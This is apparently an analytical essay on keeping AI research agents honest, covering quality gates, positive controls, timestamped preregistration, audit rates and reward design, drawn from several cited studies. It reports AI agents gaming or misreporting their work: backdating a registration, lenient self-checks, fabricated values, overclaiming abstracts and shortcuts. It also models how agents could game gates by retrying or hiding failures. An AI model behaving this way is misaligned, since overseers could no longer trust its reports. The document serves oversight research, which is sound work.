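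The program computes the main result only after the control has passed, so an agent can't look at that result before deciding whether the experiment needs repair.

The `on_fail` lines matter as much as the pass marks. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that takes a research idea through to a finished paper. Its instructions call for a pilot that checks whether the main measure differs at all between conditions. In one run, the system compared eight ways of choosing a model from a small sample and measured exactly zero bias and zero variance for all eight. Its checker printed a warning that the conditions were identical, but the system continued and wrote the paper. A later gate, which rejects numbers that no experiment produced, accepted the zeros because they were real measurements.

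### What a preregistration template for AI experiments asks

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes a template for behavioral experiments on AI models. The template requires the exact model version, full prompt text, sampling settings and compute limits. Researchers also commit to a primary outcome, a statistical test, a decision rule (which can include a minimum effect size) and rules for excluding malformed answers. They disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and confirm that data collection has not begun.

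An experiment in the same paper shows why the settings belong in the plan. It tested 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices for anchoring, in which an initial number pulls a model's estimates toward it. Some combinations showed stronger anchoring than people typically do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. An agent that could choose its combination after seeing the results could report nearly any result, including a null.

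The template covers quality checks less thoroughly. Researchers can plan in stages and state in advance how they will respond to a pilot. In the paper's example, they lengthen the context if accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items if it is above 90%. But the paper's description of the template doesn't mention positive controls or manipulation checks, whereas TU Delft has reviewers of Registered Reports look for positive controls at Stage 1.

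The limits given as an example would need to be tighter for the worked-example study, because the odds model used earlier implies that the worked example would raise a baseline of 90% by only about 3 points. With 500 problems per condition, the power to detect that increase would be about 48%. A program checking the limits would also need an explicit rule that they apply only to the old instructions.

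### Four runs of the same study

Suppose four agents carry out the specification and get these results:

| | Old | New | Control gain | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 60.2% | 69.4% | 14.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 to 15.1 | 4.3 to 14.1 | Supported |
| Run B | 59.8% | 61.0% | 15.8 | 1.2 | −4.9 to 7.3 | −3.9 to 6.3 | Informative null |
| Run C | 60.0% | 65.4% | 13.4 | 5.4 | −0.6 to 11.4 | 0.4 to 10.4 | Inconclusive |
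| Run D | 60.4% | 60.8% | 1.0 | not computed | | | Invalid |

Run B rules out an improvement of 10 points. Run C is consistent with both a 10-point improvement and no improvement, so the agent can't claim either a success or a null result.

Without the control, Run D would have looked like Run B. Its log recorded every prompt correctly, but a later step in the program cut each prompt to a maximum length, which removed both the worked example and the control instructions. As a result, the control gained only 1 point. The agent repaired the wrong part of the program, failed again and ran out of attempts.

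These verdicts resemble the four labels in VERITAS, except that a null here has to exclude the SESOI. The null rule is one-sided because the hypothesis predicts an improvement. A worked example that lowered accuracy would also count as a null, so the agent should report the estimate with the verdict.

### What each verdict should earn

A result-blind reward pays the same for Runs A and B. Run C is harder to price. The chance of an inconclusive result in a sound study depends on the true effect:

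| True improvement | Supported | Informative null | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 5 points | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| 10 points | 91% | 5% | 4% |

If the buyer paid nothing for inconclusive results, the agent would be paid 97% of the time when there is no effect but only 87% of the time when the effect is 5 points, so it would have a reason to avoid questions where it expected intermediate effects. An agent with Run C's data could also get paid by dropping a few awkward problems to push the result toward whichever conclusion was easier to reach.

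Giving full reward for an inconclusive result removes both temptations, but only if the agent has passed the sample-size check. A study with 50 problems per condition comes out inconclusive about 71% of the time when there is no effect. Without the check, it would earn as much reward as a study ten times its size. With the check, the agent earns its reward for carrying out an adequate plan, much as PCI Registered Reports accepts a completed study whose evidence turns out unclear.

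Run D earns nothing for now.

### Adding the gate to the payoffs

In the ungated model, the agent received its reward R for any completed study. A quality gate pays only if the study passes, which happens with probability *g*, so the expected payoff of one attempt is

payoff = *g* × R − c.

Suppose again that R is 1, that the adequate study costs 0.5 and that the cheap one costs 0.1. If the adequate study passes 90% of the time and the cheap one 20%, their payoffs are 0.4 and 0.1. The gate has reversed the ranking. The adequate study stays ahead as long as

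R > (difference in cost) / (difference in pass rate) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57.

A larger reward made no difference to the agent's choice without a gate, but with a gate it favors the adequate study, because that study is rewarded more often than the cheap one. If the buyer pays only 0.5, the adequate study loses 0.05 on average and the cheap one breaks even.

This changes if a failed study costs the agent nothing beyond the effort and it can try again. An agent that keeps trying until it passes needs 1/*g* attempts on average, so its payoff becomes

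payoff = R − c / *g*.

The cheap study now takes five attempts on average, costs 0.5 in all and leaves 0.50. The adequate study costs 0.56 and leaves 0.44. The cheap study wins again, and a larger reward no longer helps because R adds the same amount to both payoffs. The adequate study comes out ahead only if

(pass rate of adequate study) / (pass rate of cheap study) > (cost of adequate study) / (cost of cheap study).

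Here the adequate study passes 4.5 times as often but costs 5 times as much, so the cheap study still yields more passes for the same money. The adequate study would yield more only if the cheap study's pass rate fell below 18%.

An agent might run a quick version of a study, find that the positive control works, and stop. If the control is good enough, the buyer has received a sound experiment at low cost. Retries do harm when weak studies pass by luck, so the best use of the buyer's effort is to make lucky passes rarer. If the buyer adds another independent check with the same pass rates, the cheap study passes both checks 4% of the time and the adequate one 81%. With unlimited retries, the cheap study would then cost 2.5 per pass, far more than the reward, while the adequate one would still net 0.38.

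### Limiting attempts or charging for them

If the agent may make at most *k* attempts, its expected payoff is

payoff = (1 − (1 − *g*)^*k*) × (R − c / *g*).

| Attempts allowed | Adequate study | Cheap study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Any limit below ten attempts keeps the adequate study ahead of the cheap one. But even a limit of three raises the cheap study's chance of passing from 20% to 49%, which makes a pass weaker evidence to the buyer that the study was adequate. The limit should be just high enough to allow for repairing a bug.

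A limit on each study doesn't help if the agent can start new ones. With ten units of effort, it could make 100 low-effort attempts on 100 different hypotheses and pass 20 times, or run 20 adequate studies and pass 18 times. The buyer also has to limit the number of studies or charge for every attempt.

A small fee, anything above about 0.014 per attempt, is enough to give the adequate study the higher payoff again when retries are unlimited. At a fee of 0.05, the payoffs are 0.39 for the adequate study and 0.25 for the cheap one. The agent with ten units of effort would net 17 from adequate studies and 15 from cheap ones. A fee also helps when computation costs the agent nothing, because without one both kinds of study would eventually earn the full reward.

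These figures assume that attempts are independent, but an unfixed bug will usually make the study fail again, so retrying without a repair gains little. Rerunning a noisy check on a broken experiment is more dangerous. If a broken experiment passes a check 2.5% of the time, 20 reruns give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The specification therefore requires the agent to repeat the whole experiment on fresh problems after a repair, and the report should state how many attempts the agent made.

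### Paying for an honest report of failure

If a failed check earns nothing, the agent in Run D has spent its effort for no reward. It could do better by hiding the failure, unless an audit is likely to catch it. A small payment *h* for an honest report makes concealment less attractive, but too large a payment makes failure attractive. With one attempt per study, the payoff becomes

payoff = *g* × R + (1 − *g*) × *h* − c.

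In the example, the low-effort study overtakes the adequate one once *h* exceeds 0.43, because it fails more often and so receives the reward more often.

The limit is far lower if the agent can submit as many studies as it likes. Suppose a study that is certain to fail takes 0.02 units of effort. With ten units, the agent could run 500 of these studies and report each failure honestly. At *h* = 0.1, it would receive a total reward of 50, compared with about 18 from adequate studies. To prevent this, the reward per report would have to stay below about 0.036, which may be too little to encourage honesty. Limiting the number of rewarded reports would work better.

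The buyer could instead waive the attempt fee when the agent identifies a fault, repairs it and then passes the control. The agent would gain nothing by planting faults to repair, because the waiver only returns a fee it would have avoided by not planting them. An honest report would also let the agent try again for the full reward, a chance worth about 0.4 for an adequate study.

### Systems that treat null results differently

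Current research systems already use gates, but mostly to decide what to do next rather than what to reward. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours at a cost of about $186,000. Its planning agent turns each proposal into a machine-readable contract with five kinds of task: setting up the software, running baselines, running the main experiments, evaluating effectiveness, and further analysis. A program checks the contract's format, required fields, category names and order, so a contract for a study far too small to find anything could pass these checks.

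FARS also has gates that apply whatever the result. Before each experiment, a separate agent checks whether the planned steps match the proposal, and afterward a program checks that the output is complete.

The effectiveness evaluation, by contrast, is not outcome-neutral, because a true hypothesis is more likely to pass it than a false one. To save computing power, FARS runs the analysis experiments only if the main experiments support the claim. FARS keeps negative results and can write them up, so the evaluation is not a publication filter, but negative results receive less testing than positive ones. An unexpected pattern in the analysis experiments might expose a bug behind a false success, whereas a null caused by a bug goes to the writing stage without those experiments. Tang and colleagues do not describe any extra debugging for nulls.

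AutoResearchClaw has the opposite bias. After analyzing a result, it proceeds if the evidence supports the hypothesis, refines the experiment (up to ten times) if the results are weak but the direction seems sound, and returns to generating hypotheses if the approach looks fundamentally flawed. Under this rule, null results should get more debugging than positive ones, though Liu and colleagues don't report how often each led to another round. Positive results do get some scrutiny, because one agent on the analysis panel challenges statistical significance and another checks for leaked data.

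A simple model shows how this brings bias back. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, power is 95% and alpha is 5%. In 15% of experiments, a bug hides any effect, and in another 15%, a bug produces a false one. Debugging finds and fixes every bug, and the agent then reruns the experiment.

| Results the agent debugs | Results that are positive | Positives that are wrong | Nulls that are wrong |
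|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 19% | 18% |
| Only nulls | 58% | 17% | 5% |
| Only positives | 43% | 5% | 16% |
| All | 50% | 5% | 5% |

An agent that debugs only nulls produces reliable nulls, but 17% of its positive results are wrong, and it reports too many positives. The model understates the problem because it leaves out the false positives that reruns can produce by chance. If there is no effect and each of ten rounds has an independent 2.5% chance of a significant improvement, the chance of at least one is 22%. Real rounds often reuse data, which lowers that figure, but an agent that keeps adjusting the experiment to improve the score could raise it.

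Looking harder at a surprising null is sensible, and it led Kimi K3 to a real bug in the Prime Intellect study. The problem is debugging until the predicted effect appears. An agent that instead debugs until the positive control passes has a stopping point that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The specification enforces this by withholding the main result until the checks are complete.

A third system, *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026), keeps its hypotheses, gates, results and past failures in a YAML file, like the specification above. A hypothesis advances only after it passes the gates marked "MUST_WORK". After a failure, the system tries to repair the code, then redesigns the hypothesis, or returns to the original problem if the evidence contradicts the hypothesis. Such a gate is outcome-neutral if it requires the program to have run on real data, but not if it requires the new method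 to have beaten the old one. YouRA also checks for made-up data and hard-coded results after every run, whether or not the hypothesis succeeded.

The reviews of FARS suggest that treating null results fairly doesn't fix weak evidence. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer experts who wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers, under a standard that counts a rigorously refuted hypothesis as a full contribution. One of the better-rated papers reported a negative result about a method for sorting text by a model's attention and scored 6, 6 and 4 on a scale where 6 means acceptance. But 93% of reviews criticized the experiments, and the average score was 3.17. Even papers short enough to need few experiments often lacked the ones that would have supported their central claim.

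### Can an automated rubric train an agent?

A specification covers faults that its author can measure. Deciding whether a simplified experiment still tests the original idea takes more judgment, but a language model with a written rubric might be able to do it. Its scores can serve as a training reward only if they are consistent enough to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, tested this with Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes and part of one GPU to reproduce it. If the full experiment is too large, the agent should run a faithful smaller version. One language model writes a rubric without seeing the missing figure. A second model then spends up to ten minutes inspecting the agent's code, history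 and results, and can rerun the code.

The judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five qualities: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithful implementation, good use of the computing budget and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of the five scores. Falck and colleagues averaged the reward over three judgments per attempt and used it to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a larger coding model, which was GPT-5.5 in the final tests.

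Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone, by the judge's scores, on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the held-out tasks from other sciences. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times with feedback from the judge barely helped. Faraday also took fewer shortcuts in the examples that Falck and colleagues inspected by hand, though these came from the tasks with the largest gaps in its favor. In one, a neural network had to learn a precise rhythm. When training failed, the coding model proposed setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

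The same rubric judge supplied the training reward and the test scores, so independent evidence from people is important. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the rubric judge's agreement with human experts was 0.19, compared with 0.15 for a judge with a general prompt. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.30. Falck and colleagues picked tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so these figures may understate the usual agreement. In another comparison, experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, all chosen because the rubric judge strongly favored Faraday. The rubric judge was at least steadier, reducing noise as much with three judgments as the general judge did with eight.

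Replica shows that an automated rubric can train an agent on long research tasks, but its reward depends partly on what the agent finds. Two of its five scores depend on resembling a known result, so a careful small-scale replication that found no effect could lose up to 0.4. The judge also averages the scores, so an attempt with a worthless implementation could still earn 0.8 if it did well on everything else, whereas a gate on implementation quality would give it nothing.

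Tasks with known answers still have the advantage of working like positive controls, since an agent that finds nothing where the paper found a strong effect will usually score badly. A training program could use these tasks to teach agents to detect effects, and add tasks with a known null so that agents don't learn to find an effect every time. It could then use the result-blind gate for open questions.

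Benchmarks are beginning to score related behavior. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes ReplicatorBench, which grades agents partly on whether they follow their own preregistered plan. Because ReplicatorBench is designed to test agents, it provides little evidence of how they would respond to being rewarded for following the plan.

AutoResearchClaw provides the closest thing to a comparison with and without a gate. When Liu and colleagues removed the gate against invented numbers, accepted papers rose from three in ten to five in ten, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced. They did not train the agents in either condition, and the gate targets fabrication rather than weak experiments.

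FARS, AutoResearchClaw, YouRA and Replica therefore leave open the main question of whether training with a quality gate would lead an agent to run better experiments or only to pass the gate. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with a result-blind reward, some with the gate and some without, and then giving them studies containing planted effects that the gate doesn't check. If ungated copies detected 60% of the effects and gated copies 80%, about 80 planted cases per group would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. The result would apply only to the copies tested, so researchers would also need to repeat the training several times with and without the gate.

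## Verifying that the checks were run and mean what they claim

If an agent is rewarded for passing checks, its own report that it passed them is weak evidence. The buyer needs to know that the agent fixed the plan before seeing any results, that someone ran the checks as written, and that an experiment that passes them could have detected the effect.

### Was the plan fixed first?

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, such as the 64 characters produced by the commonly used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing "10 points" to "11 points" in a plan produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same hash. An agent can therefore send the buyer the hash of its plan and reveal the plan later, when the buyer can confirm that the two match.

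The hash shows what the file contained, but not when the agent wrote it. A system outside the project, such as a public registry or the buyer's server, has to record the hash with the time from its own clock.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, studied whether an AI agent could choose its own question and carry it through to a finished paper. After a pilot run, Fujimura froze the system, recorded the SHA-256 hash of every file, and registered a plan to count the next five runs and exclude the pilot. Fujimura also committed to report every run that started and to repeat none after seeing its result. After three more runs, knowing their results, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as the first of the five, and never made the last run.

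The frozen files partly support counting the pilot, because they show that it used the same instructions and settings as the later runs. But Fujimura already knew that the pilot had succeeded. The paper reports the change as a deviation, so readers can calculate the result with and without the pilot. Every run produced a finished paper. Five successes out of five rule out a failure rate above 45% with 95% confidence, while the four originally planned runs rule out only rates above 53%.

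The study also shows why an agent shouldn't track its own time. In three of the five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all times from a separate managing agent's records, but does not mention an outside timestamp for the plan itself.

Registration can also come too late. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measures how well AI models catch faults in work that other models produced. An AI agent designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction. It registered one analysis a day after computing the main comparison, in a document that claimed the registration came first. The project's file history contradicted the document, and the project withdrew it. A program could prevent this by blocking an analysis until its plan has an outside timestamp.

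Even a reliable timestamp can't show that the agent wrote the plan before seeing the data. The buyer can ensure this by withholding the data until the hash of the plan arrives. In the worked-example study, the buyer could withhold the arithmetic problems or, if the agent generates its own, the random seed that determines them.

### Were the checks run as written?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. Scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied the problems and set the conditions a paper had to meet, which the agents knew from the start. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, mostly because the paper did not match its code, reported numbers the records contradicted, or claimed work the agent had never done. The required files and records,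 which could include a time-stamped plan written before the main runs, were inadequate in 128 submissions.

Lee and colleagues examined the full records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-verification in 58. In these, the agent treated a narrow check as proof of something broader, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. An AI system drafted these judgments and three researchers checked each one. The six submissions without lenient self-verification all came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The published list of the 64 includes none from GPT-6 Astra, which passed the whole integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. The rate may therefore be lower among the best current agents.

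One agent, running Claude Fable 5, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings each, but its launch script covered only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, and took the list of expected runs from the launch script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, though four planned experiments had never started. A completion check should take its list from the registered plan, so that a mistake in the launch script can't carry over into the check.

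Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had to reproduce a published model of molecular energies before building on it, but its version fell short of the required accuracy. After many experiments, the agent described the gap in the paper as "disclosed under-convergence", meaning training that had stopped too early, and argued that a further check made the gap harmless. In its last round of checks, it counted formatting errors, leftover placeholders and finished runs, then declared the paper finished.

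This agent disclosed that the baseline check failed, so a careful reader can discount the results, but the disclosure doesn't make the experiment any more sensitive. In the specification for the worked-example study, each check has an `on_fail` line that sets what happens if the check fails. The buyer's program should apply that consequence rather than leave it to the agent, because an agent that has already done most of the work has a reason to continue despite a failed check.

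Similarly, in Fujimura's last run, the agent was studying whether satellite data help match wetlands with similar water conditions. It had written a rule in advance for when it would have to qualify its claim. Its planned controls, which included scrambled satellite data, then produced changes as large as the real data did. The draft abstract claimed an improvement anyway and did not apply the rule. A reviewing agent from another model family, with access to the records, caught the omission, and the final paper stated that no improvement attributable to the satellite data had been established.

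The same reviewer reran each of the five first drafts from a copy of its files. Each time, a single command regenerated the results without calling any AI model, and the numbers matched those reported. Rerunning from a clean copy, which contains only the files the plan lists, can also reveal hidden dependencies. The faulty script in the regularizer example loaded models from an old, untreated experiment. On a clean copy those models would be missing, so the script would crash instead of reporting a null.

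Judges should also read the logs and code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* found that an AI auditor detected faults far better with logs and code than with the paper alone. The AutoResearchEval judge also agreed more with experts when it had the agent's files (0.75) than when it didn't (0.53).

### Does passing show that the experiment was sensitive?

Rerunning the code repeats any bug in it. The script that drops the worked example would produce the same null result every time, and each number in the report would still match the logs.

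Dong measured how many errors consistency checks miss. The study used 74 small scientific programs with known outputs, each with one correct and one faulty report. In 49 of the faulty cases, the report, results file and log disagreed somewhere. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three. A program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 inconsistent cases and none of the 25 consistent ones. An AI auditor caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000.

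In these examples the scientific program was correct and only the reported number was wrong, so rerunning the program exposed nearly all the faults. Neither tracing nor rerunning can reveal that the program tests the wrong thing. This happened in another of Dong's studies, which tested whether a clearer specification helps an auditor find a fault in a program. The auditor read the same program with the original specification, a clarified one and a placebo of the same length. An automated gate confirmed that the program was identical in all three conditions, but it was the wrong program. The script had looked it up by problem, and one problem could have two solutions. The auditor completed 384 readings before the agent running the study noticed that a program's output did not match its recorded test results.

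Every gate in that study had passed. Like the completion program that relied on the launch script's list, the gate compared two things that shared a mistake. The study needed faulty programs, so a better gate would have run each program against its tests just before the auditor read it and confirmed that the program failed.

The reviewer reproduced the numbers in Fujimura's pilot but pointed out that the correction being tested had little to correct, so the null result was largely predictable.

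### Planted effects held by the buyer

The most direct test of sensitivity is to run planted effects through the same code as the real data, without telling the agent which cases are planted.

For the worked-example study, the agent could submit a program that takes two sets of instructions and a set of problems, collects the language model's answers and reports the difference in accuracy. The buyer records the program's hash and runs it on a clean machine, without the agent. One comparison is the real one, 12 contain the earlier 10-point planted effect (correct answers in a quarter of the prompts), and 8 use two identical sets of instructions.

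With 500 problems per condition, a sound program detects each planted effect about 91% of the time. The buyer could require it to detect at least 9 of the 12:

| State of the program | Chance of detecting one planted effect | Chance of detecting at least 9 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 91% | 98% |
| A bug halves every effect | 37% | 1% |
| A bug removes every effect | 2.5% | almost 0% |

In the earlier specification, 31% of experiments with halved effects passed the single control. The 12 planted effects are also the same size as the smallest effect of interest, while the effect in that control was 5 points larger. The 8 identical pairs serve as negative controls.

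This arrangement removes several weaknesses in the cases above, because the agent can't choose an easy control, run it through different code or decide what to do about a failure. But the buyer still has to check separately that the real effect could show up on these problems, because planted answers can't show this.

### How often to audit

The buyer doesn't have to test every study this thoroughly if a failed audit costs the agent enough. Suppose a shortcut saves the agent *g*. On average, the shortcut stops being worthwhile if

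audit rate × detection rate × penalty > *g*.

The penalty is everything the agent loses when an audit catches it, including the reward. In the earlier example, the agent saves 0.4 by running the inadequate study instead of the adequate one, and the reward is 1. If it loses only the reward, the penalty is 1. Plausible detection rates, based on Dong's results, are 30% for eight readings of short, general-purpose programs, 62% for one reading of scientific code, and 92% for the reports with consistent wrong numbers.

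| Detection rate | Audit rate needed if the penalty is 1 | Audit rate needed if the penalty is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | impossible | 27% |
| 62% | 65% | 13% |
| 92% | 43% | 9% |

With the weakest auditor, withholding the reward wouldn't deter the shortcut even if the buyer audited every study. Skipping the implementation checks saves only 0.2, so deterring it would require half these audit rates. Even with the weakest auditor, auditing two studies in three would be enough.

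None of these detection rates comes from agents trained under a penalty. The penalty applies only to shortcuts the auditor detects, so an agent may learn to rely on the ones the auditor misses. The buyer can check for this by excluding some planted effects from the reward. If agents pass more audits but detect no more of these effects, the audits have stopped measuring what they should.

### When the auditor is wrong

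Auditors also raise false alarms, which penalize honest agents. Allowing for these, the condition becomes

audit rate × (detection rate − false alarm rate) × penalty > *g*.

In a single reading of scientific code, Dong's auditor flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. To deter a shortcut worth 0.4, the audit rate times the penalty has to exceed about 0.95. An honest agent would then lose an average of 0.19 per study to mistaken penalties, more than a third of the 0.5 it earns from an adequate study. On the general-purpose programs, where the auditor flagged 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones, honest agents would lose 0.46 per study and have almost no reason to take part.

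A second test can protect honest agents. Suppose the AI auditor sends each study it flags to the planted-effect test, and the agent is penalized only if the study fails that test too. A sound program fails it about 2% of the time, so the false alarm rate drops from 20% to about 0.4%, and an honest agent's average loss falls to about 0.002. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent and that the shortcut makes the experiment insensitive.

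Reading the flags also helps. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of the 74 correct reports, but 8 of those flags were right, because the test materials themselves contained mistakes, such as a wrong unit label. The false alarm rate was therefore about 5%, rather than the 16% that counting all 12 flags would give.

Repeated readings by the same auditor help less than independent readings would. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty general-purpose programs, and eight readings caught 30%. Eight independent readings, each with a 10.7% catch rate, would have caught 60%, but the auditor's readings tended to find the same faults.

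The wording of the task also matters. When Dong's instructions presented one step of a scientific program as if it should solve the whole problem, eight readings flagged 69% of correct programs and 88% of faulty ones. After Dong rewrote the task to focus on that step, those rates fell to 36% and 73%. A buyer should therefore measure both rates with the instructions the auditor will use.

An auditor also needs positive controls, meaning work that deserves to pass. The judge model in Lee and colleagues' benchmark agreed with the scientists on all 41 of their criticisms about whether papers had met the research goal, but a judge that failed every paper would have done the same. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether this judge would recognize a good paper, and neither do the main results, since none of the 135 submissions passed. The judge was fairly consistent. In a separate test, it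 gave 86.5% of papers the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for a judge using Claude Opus 5.5.

### What verification costs

Automated review takes much less time than the research. Lee and colleagues' agents spent 1,943 hours producing their papers, and the judge spent 63 hours grading them, about 3% as long. Fujimura's five reviews took 196 minutes in total, about 7% of the 49 hours of active work on the drafts. If a buyer audited a fifth of its studies at either rate, the audits would add less than 2% to the research time.

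These figures exclude preparation. The scientists in Lee and colleagues' project had to describe what a good answer would look like, and made 112 edits to the instructions and grading criteria. Reviews can also take many rounds. In Dong's project, an AI reviewer took 3 to 21 rounds to approve each report, and always raised a substantial objection in the second-to-last round. Many of the later objections concerned the previous round's repairs.

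Checking with planted effects takes more computation. The 20 extra comparisons in the worked-example study would need 20,000 answers from the language model, while the study and its own control need 1,500. That is feasible for short arithmetic problems, especially if only flagged studies go through the test. If each observation is a full training run, the buyer will have to rely more on reruns and on reading the code.

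### Searching for ways a result could fail

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could be wrong. They propose this standard for claims that agents draw from existing data, which they think only a new experiment could confirm. Researchers have always known that they should try to break their own conclusions, but doing so took time away from the next paper. An agent can produce attempts at refutation as easily as it produces analyses, so there is less excuse for leaving them out. Fa and Culjak want journals to require a runnable analysis package with each submission and to encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim.

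Their paper concentrates on doubtful positive findings, but the proposal also suits null results. A reviewing agent would then challenge the claim that the experiment would have detected the effect if it existed. The agent could plant smaller and smaller effects until the program misses them, or trace one prompt through the code to see what reaches the model.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey to show how easily agents can support opposite conclusions. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded. The first agent reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068) for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter of blood. The second reported a difference of almost zero.

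The second agent gave its result per single unit, though. Converted to the first agent's scale, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. If the true difference were 0.045, the second analysis would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The two results are therefore compatible, and the second analysis had too little power for its null result to refute the first.

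An attempt to refute a study therefore needs the same evidence of sensitivity as the study itself. An agent rewarded for trying to break a claim, whatever it finds, could run a few weak tests and report that the claim survived. An agent rewarded for every objection has an incentive to object even to sound studies. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one objection to about 64% of sound studies. The buyer could instead hide known faults in some of the studies under review, pay the reviewer for finding them, and confirm any other objection on fresh data before acting on it.

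The reviewer should probably not be the model that did the work. In Dong's study of scientific code, the model that had written the programs caught 47 percentage points fewer of the faulty ones in eight readings than a model from another company did in eight. It also wrongly flagged half as many correct programs, so part of the gap may come from a tendency to flag fewer programs of any kind.
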